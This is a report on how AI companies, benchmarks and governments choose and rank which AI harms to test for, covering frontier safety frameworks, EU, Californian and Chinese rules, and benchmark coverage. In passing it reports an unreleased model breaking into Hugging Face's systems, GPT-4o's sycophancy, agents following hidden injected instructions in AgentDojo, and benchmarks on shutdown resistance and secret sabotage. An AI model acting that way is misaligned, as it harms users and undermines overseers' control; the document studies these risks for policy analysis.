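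The document sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's other definition of severe harm, which refers to "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If the other definition means at least 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, the new thresholds are one fortieth of the deaths and one two-hundredth of the money. The financial damage implicitly treated as equal to one death also falls, from about $100 million to $20 million. Both definitions are now in force, and the new one was written to fit the law. Only the new one requires the damage to come from one incident, so the 3,000 scattered deaths from bad medical advice would not count towards its threshold of 50.

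OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks on this list, but for manipulation it has only a paragraph calling its approach "exploratory". The company says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and it thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Without tiers, no test result for manipulation could move a model into a higher one, though readers of the list would think OpenAI covers the risk. The first MLCommons benchmark had a similar gap, since it defined thirteen categories but had prompts for only seven.

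OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. An influence operation involves many accounts and messages, and investigators can see the pattern only once people are using the model. Still, monitoring finds campaigns only after they have started, and only where the company can see how people use its model.

OpenAI did not add persuasion back to its Preparedness Framework when it published the new document. It wrote that the framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

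### Google and Anthropic

The first framework from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not manipulation. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

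The two companies could disagree partly because they choose categories differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, starts with the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets each critical level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to that harm. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't require a risk to be measurable before including it, so it can name a risk before developing tests for it.

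It has since made some progress on those tests. Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment in which researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group had no AI, another used a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and the third used a model without that steering. The researchers then measured attitudes again, along with behaviour. They looked at how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it.

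The experiment weakens the claim that nobody can test for manipulation before release, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure extreme manipulation. To test whether a model could convince almost anyone to act against their interests, researchers would have to try to talk volunteers into hurting themselves, which no ethics board should allow. Changing an election would also take much more than changing answers in a study. Google DeepMind itself calls its critical level for manipulation exploratory.

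Google also gives manipulation a lower standing than some other risks. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to catch significant but less extreme risks earlier. It set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). It set none for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it says it may add more. A model just below the critical level for manipulation therefore triggers less of a response than one just below the critical level for biological weapons.

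Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in words rather than numbers, as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. This sounds like a higher bar than OpenAI's, but the individual thresholds vary. The threshold for new chemical or biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Other thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research in fields such as AI and weapons development.

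Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it "prioritize[s] most". Like OpenAI, it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. It addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Putting a risk on Anthropic's list also has different consequences than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but a threshold that leads to an industry-wide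 recommendation binds the company less than one that leads to a pause.

Companies also draw on each other's criteria. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with helping to inspire its five criteria. If several companies share criteria, a harm that doesn't meet them at one company is likely not to meet them at the others.

### What tracking did for cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

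OpenAI acted on the suspicion alone. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It told the public the day after reaching its conclusion.

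Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with the largest planned training run still on hold. The threshold does not fully explain these delays, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

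On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that could run commands on the computer. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

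The threshold therefore led to expert testing, public warnings, stronger safeguards and some delay, but no ban. OpenAI can fairly say that the framework allows this, since it permits the release of a Critical model once its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI's leaders decide what is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 review, had criticised version 2 for not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and said that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the rewrite on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

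Harms outside the framework do get some testing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for how the model handles conversations about self-harm and how it treats teenagers who may be becoming emotionally dependent on it. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor across the main set of everyday safety tests. These tests use difficult examples from real conversations, and they may well affect more people's lives than the tests for cyberattacks. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt development if a model scores badly on them.

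Under the 2023 framework, if OpenAI had suspected in August that Astra could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, it would have had to treat this as a Critical risk and reduce the risk before developing the model further. Version 2 has no such threshold and doesn't require anyone to test for this ability. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

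## How governments fix the list of harms

No law specified which risks OpenAI's framework had to cover when the company dropped persuasion from it in April 2025. Three months later, the European Commission published a code of practice that requires every signatory to assess four risks, including manipulation. Other governments have also begun to fix parts of the list. California sets a minimum number of victims, and China tells companies how many test questions to write on each subject. The UK and US governments have changed the priorities of their own testing and standards bodies.

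### Four named risks and a filter

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, sets out a way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding.

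The code names four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** The model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

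A company that signs has to write scenarios for each of these, run state-of-the-art tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company itself decides which other risks are systemic. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples that it must draw on, including discrimination, threats to privacy, damage to the environment, and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The company then analyses each risk for three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Speed and difficulty of reversal also count, but they aren't essential. The code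 doesn't require the company to test for risks that it decides aren't systemic.

A chatbot's false story about an actor's arrest would probably be listed as "false content" and then removed, because a small, old model can make up an arrest too. OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes the story for much the same reason. Discrimination is less clear-cut. A company could argue that weak models also discriminate, so the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. A critic could reply that only a capable model will be used to screen millions of applicants. The company decides, but it has to report on its process to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

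Companies have less freedom with the four named risks. For each one, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, it may use a different criterion if tiers don't suit them. (The framework that OpenAI published to comply with the law has no tiers for manipulation.) But companies still choose where each tier begins. They must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and because the code gives no formula for combining the separate risks, they decide how much weight each one gets.

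### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". About five to eight companies fall under it, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

A risk has to meet two conditions to count as catastrophic. First, the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

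The second condition excludes some very serious harms:

| What happens | Does the definition cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model coaches someone through a nerve gas attack that injures 60 people | Yes | It involves a chemical weapon and more than 50 victims |
| A model, acting alone, steals $2 billion from a bank | Yes | It is theft without human oversight |
| A model helps a man build an ordinary bomb that kills 60 people | No | The bomb isn't one of the listed weapons, and a person carried out the attack |
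| Scammers use a model to steal $2 billion from a million pensioners | No | People run the scams, in many separate incidents |
| A hoax written by a model changes the result of an election | No | Nobody dies and no property is lost |

The bomb and the nerve gas attack show that the legislature ranked harms partly by their cause. This ranking is defensible if a frontier model adds little to what bomb-makers could already find, and the police can charge the bomber under ordinary criminal law. California also deals with some AI harms in other laws, such as its 2025 law on companion chatbots, so another law may address a harm that this definition excludes. But a company can leave all three uncovered cases out of the plan this law requires.

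As the bill went through the legislature, its threshold for victims fell from more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one. The threshold for property damage stayed at $1 billion, so the amount of damage that counts as much as one victim doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

### Fifty questions or twenty

China has gone furthest in prescribing the test itself. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is partly meant to support the registration of chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion.

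The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group | Share of all the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
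| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |

If a question bank followed these proportions, each risk in the first two groups would have 4.4% of the weight and each of the others 1.8%, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. A bank needs 50 questions on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, which is a risk in the first group, and 50 on discrimination by occupation. It needs only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health, the same number as on disclosing trade secrets.

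Discrimination has the highest group minimum because the drafters split it into nine risks, while violence, obscenity and pornography share one. The order is different under the standard's rules for keywords, which companies can use to filter training data and check answers. Political content, the first group, ranks highest, with at least 200 keywords required for each risk. Each kind of discrimination requires at least 100, and the other 14 risks have no minimum.

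The minimums add up to only 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. If it wrote all of them about trade secrets, that risk would have 44.5% of the weight. The first two groups together could have anywhere from 42.5% to 86% of the weight. The government's apparent ranking therefore sets only minimum weights, and a company that wants a good score could fill the rest of the bank with subjects its model handles well.

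To test a model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This pass mark further weakens the ranking. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on overthrowing the system, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that failed them all would lose 2.5 percentage points. It could still pass this part of the assessment, although it is hard to imagine Chinese regulators approving such a model. If the bank has 20 questions on endangering health, failing all of those that appear in the sample would lower the model's score by about one point.

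A separate test draws on a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups. The model has to refuse 95% of the questions sampled from the bank. No minimum applies to questions about health, so a company could leave out requests for help with suicide.

Another 500 questions check that the model doesn't refuse too much. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

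### The UK institute drops "safety"

A government that runs its own tests can change how it ranks harms without passing a law. When the UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts this goal with the change in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

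In a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK government, 2025), Kyle wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and that Britain couldn't seize AI's opportunities without dealing with them. He added that the change matched what the public expected of the institute, and that others were dealing with bias and free speech. In a written statement to Parliament, the government said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 goal, which mentioned bias and misinformation.

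Critics objected at once. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned". A statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* pointed out that bias is already causing concrete harm and called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* saw the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses of their own.

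Both sides appealed to public opinion. The American raters in *PluriHarms* rated prompts involving crime and harm to children as worse than those involving social harm, which fits Kyle's priorities. But people who consider a harm milder may still want somebody to test for it. Public opinion matters less here than whether anyone else in government has the staff and access to test advanced models for bias. If someone does, the institute can specialise with little loss. Kyle's letter says others are addressing the subject, while the statement in UKAuthority says it is unclear whether any plan remains.

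### Misinformation in the US framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

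The plan presented this as protecting free speech. It said that government policy shouldn't interfere with free expression, and that AI systems the government buys should reflect the truth instead of a social agenda. The concern is real because officials can be wrong about what is false, and a company that wants government contracts may suppress whatever the government calls misinformation.

But a voluntary guide doesn't order anyone to suppress anything, and chatbots do make up facts. Removing the word also leaves companies with less guidance on a harm they can measure. The plan called for testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. So under the plan, the government may test for some kinds of misleading political content even as it deletes the general category from NIST's guidance.

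NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In August 2026, more than a year later, its website still carried the 2023 framework. In a notice above the framework, NIST described the instruction and said it was working on a revised version.

Meanwhile, the agency has kept working on other risks. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested public comment on a draft document. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people get from an AI system, and testers often measure it for tasks such as making biological weapons. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence".

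None of this requires companies to test for anything. On the day Trump signed that order, the White House also announced an accord with the industry. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The same harms under three sets of rules

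The European, Californian and Chinese rules treat the same harms very differently:

| Harm | EU code | California's definition | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Named risk | Covered, if it could cause enough damage | No separate entry, though "endangering national security" may cover it |
| Manipulating millions of voters | Named risk | Not covered | No separate entry, though "false and harmful information" may cover it |
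| Discriminatory answers | An example, which the company may filter out | Not covered | Nine entries, at least 450 questions |
| A false story about an actor's arrest | Probably filtered out | Not covered | Entries for reputation and honour, at least 40 questions |
| Calls to overthrow the government | No separate entry | Not covered | One entry, at least 50 questions |

The lists differ partly because the rules regulate different things. The EU and California regulate the most advanced models, so they focus on what a model could do or help people do. China's standard applies to services for the public and mostly concerns the content of their answers. It has no separate entry for cyberattacks or loss of control, which the EU and California both cover.

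But the governments also disagree about values. The EU code lists freedom of expression among the things a model might damage. A chatbot that refused every request to argue for a change of political system would do well on part of the Chinese test, while a European assessor might count those refusals as evidence of harm.

### Who should set the order?

No measurement can settle whether rigging an election is worse than killing someone. If the order of harms depends on values, the people who will live with the harms seem to have a better claim to set it than a few engineers or doctoral students, and they usually do so through elections. Voters can remove legislators, unlike benchmark makers, and legislatures also work more openly than most test makers. Anyone could see California's bill move from 100 victims to 50 and complain to a representative.

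AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from releasing the models they test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, argues that government should define the hazards, as it does for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for manipulation.

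However, elected legislatures set few of the priorities described above. California's legislature did write its own definition. In the EU, elected politicians passed the AI Act, but the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they revised it after feedback from companies, civil society and other experts. Kyle was acting as a minister when he changed the UK institute's focus, and the White House, not Congress, instructed NIST. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, and the organisations that drafted its standard included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The American proposal would also leave the details to agencies.

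Even a legislature that did all the work itself would have conflicts of interest. Politicians who benefit from false stories have a reason to leave misinformation off the list, and those in power have a reason to classify criticism of themselves as a harm. Majorities may also neglect harms such as discrimination that fall mainly on minorities. People all over the world use the models, but only those in the legislature's own state or country can vote for its members.

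Legislators are also poorly placed to judge how likely each harm is, though being elected gives them a good claim to decide how bad it would be. This matters if a category's weight should reflect both. California's law roughly separates the two judgements. The legislature decided how much damage counts as catastrophic and left companies to work out which models might cause it, though independent experts would be more trustworthy than companies for this. China's minimum question counts combine the two judgements in one number, so nobody can tell whether trade secrets get 20 questions because the drafters thought leaks were mild or because they thought leaks were rare.

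The likelihood of a harm can also change faster than the law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A model can go from planning to release in less than two years.

Elected bodies have the strongest claim to decide which harms are tested for when they set a minimum. If a law requires tests for biological weapons, a university or newspaper can still test for defamation, and voters who care about discrimination can press for a longer list. A government that removes a harm from its own tests or guidance needs a stronger justification, because outside testers may not have the same access to unreleased models. It should at least be able to name the body that will test for that harm instead.

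## What the choice does to attention

A harm can get attention even if no benchmark, company framework or law lists it, because a developer may notice it or a newspaper may write about it. But Yu and colleagues warn that good benchmark scores can create a false sense of security and distract people from other risks. Whether they are right depends on which harms existing tests cover and whether that coverage changes what developers do.

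### Nearly 195,000 questions, none on escaping oversight

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's code of practice, which lists 22 characteristics that can make a model dangerous. Thirteen are capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and nine are tendencies, such as making up facts. The researchers used five benchmarks that leading AI companies often report, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A language model then classified the 194,955 questions by which of the 22 characteristics they tested. Its labels largely matched those that experts gave to 597 questions by hand.

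On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code concerned hallucination (stating false things as fact), 31.2% unreliable performance and 17.2% bias. These shares overlap because one question can test several things. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the characteristics under the code's four named risks. The last column here counts only the questions about the most directly relevant capability:

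| Named risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the capability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17, on such weapons and materials |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31, on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5, on acting autonomously |

Manipulation looks well covered only because the researchers counted hallucination and bias as parts of it, although a model that gets a date wrong in a history exam isn't manipulating anyone. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself. Even the 0.4% for loss of control overstates its coverage, since most of those questions test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

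The choice of benchmarks strongly affects these results. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of them were labelled as tests of hallucination because a model might answer wrongly. MMLU wasn't written to find dangerous capabilities, and an exam question couldn't show whether a model escapes oversight, because testers have to give the model tools and watch what it does. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run specialised and often confidential tests with outside groups. They conclude that the benchmarks companies commonly publish can't by themselves show that a model meets the code, and the figures support that.

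Some of the labels are hard to believe. The language model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although they are academic questions. But if the model applied labels too freely, it is even more striking that some categories have no questions.

### What safety tests cover

Reviews of purpose-built safety tests give a fairer picture. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined, 170 test known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of prompts that have bypassed safeguards before. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk. Five deal with problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety problems, and two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

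Fixed questions can only cover harms that someone has already thought of, so the figure of 170 isn't damning in itself. But people may wrongly take a good score as evidence about harms the benchmark doesn't test, and this mistake is easy to make because most of the benchmarks don't specify what they leave out.

Developers also use few of the tests that exist. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. It also reviewed 29 model releases that ranked near the top of a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety results. The others used 14 of the open datasets between them, most often TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Eleven releases also used undisclosed company data, so the developers may have tested for more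 harms than the public could see.

New datasets often reuse old ones. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their contents from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse also means that datasets drawing on a much-copied one may omit the same harms.

Coverage has since improved for some of the capabilities that Prandi and colleagues found untested. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. Six of the benchmarks, all from 2025 or 2026, focus on autonomy and control, including self-replication, secret sabotage and resistance to being shut down. Nine cover dangers that arise when several agents interact.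 None focuses on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request.

These counts are a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. All nine multi-agent benchmarks, for example, run in simulated settings and give the agents limited tools. One researcher first decided what each benchmark covers, and language models then checked those decisions for mistakes, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

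### How a test could steer attention

Tests may steer attention toward the harms they measure, though gaps in coverage don't prove it. A test gives a harm a score that managers can compare between models. Managers make the score a target, and developers train the model until the score improves. A harm without a test has no score, so the model can get worse on it without anyone noticing, and developers spend their time on the harms they can measure.

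An episode at OpenAI in 2025 supports the claim that developers can fail to notice harms they don't test for. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their angry or impulsive ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained the following week that its usual tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

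OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the release, but they lacked a result that could outweigh the good scores. OpenAI might have released the model even with a bad sycophancy score, but a bad score would have been harder to ignore than a few testers' unease.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence entered OpenAI's routine tests after two deaths and two lawsuits.

| Date | Event |
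|---|---|
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o names emotional reliance as a subject for further study |
| October 2024 | The boy's mother sues Character.AI |
| April 2025 | A 16-year-old in California dies by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI, which denies responsibility |
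| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes scores from new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and makes both subjects part of its standard safety tests |

The dates don't prove that the lawsuits caused the new tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, before the California lawsuit, it said it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. It must also have had some way to measure the problem already, because *Helping people when they need it most*, which it posted on the day of the lawsuit, reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But OpenAI didn't publish scores from the new tests until 14 months after it named emotional reliance as a concern.

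The California case also involved self-harm, which had been in OpenAI's standard tests for years. In the August post, the company listed long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards needed strengthening. Many tests would miss failures in long conversations, since 143 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use a single question and answer. Tests for a category of harm can therefore miss the way the harm happens.

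The new tests came with an update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions from before and after the update. A language model graded whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules. These are some of the failure rates:

| Category | August version | October version | Change in failures |
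|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | −15% |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

The two new categories had the highest failure rates in August, and their rates fell the most by October. As the argument about attention predicts, the model did worst on harms outside the routine tests and improved quickly once the company worked on them.

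There are other explanations for part of the pattern. The failure rates come from difficult examples, not average conversations, so a new test can produce a poor first score simply because its makers collected the worst cases. A category that starts at 72.7% also has more room to improve. And OpenAI created the tests for the same launch as the update, so the company's concern about these harms may have led to both. The figures show that developers can cut a failure rate sharply when they target a harm, but not whether the test led OpenAI to do so.

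A better score may also overstate the progress. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. OpenAI's graders check whether an answer breaks its policy on unhealthy attachment, but a user could become dependent on a chatbot over a year of answers that all comply. A fall in failures from 49.3% to 2.4% therefore doesn't mean that dependence among users fell nearly as much.

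In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI committed to running the tests on future models. It then extended its testing to danger signs spread across several conversations, and in 2026 it reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had risen by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Whether safety spreads to untested harms

If training against one harm also made a model safer in other ways, gaps in testing would matter less. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, 2026) looked for this effect in a small model that they had first trained to be helpful without regard for safety. That model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests in HarmBench.

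The researchers then trained copies of the model on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. They repeated this with four sets of written principles, based on different ideas about ethics, to guide the safe answers.

Every narrowly trained copy became much safer across HarmBench as a whole. Even the worst copy's rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points, although it still answered more than a third of the requests harmfully. The researchers removed every example involving weapons from the harassment set and every example involving misinformation from the illegal set, and the models still got better at refusing such requests. The copies trained on many kinds of harm were safer still.

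This is good evidence that training on tested harms also helps with untested ones. But HarmBench's requests all ask for something bad that the model should refuse, so training it to refuse requests for harassment can easily carry over to requests about weapons. Emotional dependence is different because a lonely person who wants to talk hasn't asked for anything wrong, and a refusal could make things worse. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse harmful requests for years, yet the August version of GPT-5 still failed most of the mental health test.

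Safe conversation doesn't guarantee safe action either. Li and colleagues describe SafePro, a benchmark of 275 professional tasks for agents. The models could generally identify what was unsafe, but most of them acted unsafely about half the time or more. Telling them to be safe lowered that rate by only 5–10%.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve recent models on four agent benchmarks and found that the safest models differed from one benchmark to another. Grok 4.20 did worst at refusing harmful tasks but best on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best at refusing harmful tasks, but they followed AgentDojo's hidden instructions every time.

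The AgentDojo results look odd, so this isn't strong evidence that safety doesn't carry over. The same two models never fell for the hidden instructions in InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues think that very capable agents follow every instruction they come across, but that doesn't explain why these agents ignored the ones in InjecAgent. A scoring error could explain the difference, so somebody should repeat the AgentDojo test before others rely on its results.

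### A benchmark for animals

Some campaigners have built a test hoping that AI companies would start to count a harm they had ignored. In *Road to AnimalHarmBench*, Kaņepājs and Li (2025) describe how they made a benchmark for harm to animals. The idea came up after a conference at Princeton in October 2023, and volunteers began and dropped several versions over the next year. An organisation called AI for Animals then hired Kaņepājs to finish the benchmark, which took about three months of full-time work and a few hundred dollars of computing.

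The benchmark has more than 3,000 questions, such as how to torture a small animal. Some were first asked on Reddit. Three language models classify each answer as raising, lowering or not affecting the risk of harm to animals.

Kaņepājs and Li chose what to measure partly by asking what companies would accept. They considered speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, but doubted that companies or the public would want models to minimise it. They also considered checking only whether an answer took animals' interests into account at all, which animal advocates would have found too weak. They settled on the risk of harm, which fitted an EU treaty requiring governments to fully consider animal welfare in their technology policies.

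Kaņepājs and other campaigners spent eight months pressing for the EU's code of practice to mention animals. The final text mentions "non-human welfare", but not as one of the four named risks, so a company may still exclude it.

Animals therefore got a test, scores for ten models and a place in the code. Getting companies to treat the scores as targets has been harder. Kaņepājs and Li name no company that had adopted the benchmark, and say companies made little use of an earlier system for scoring how well AI answers served animals. They conclude that "developing a benchmark is not enough" without new laws or direct work with companies.

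The score was also a questionable target. A commenter on their article pointed out that the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.35 to 0.40, and Kaņepājs agreed that this could make the results less convincing. Human judges did only a little better, at about 0.5. The commenter was also uneasy about marking models down for reflecting moral views that most people hold. Another reader replied that measuring harm to animals doesn't commit anyone to a view on how much it should count against other goals.

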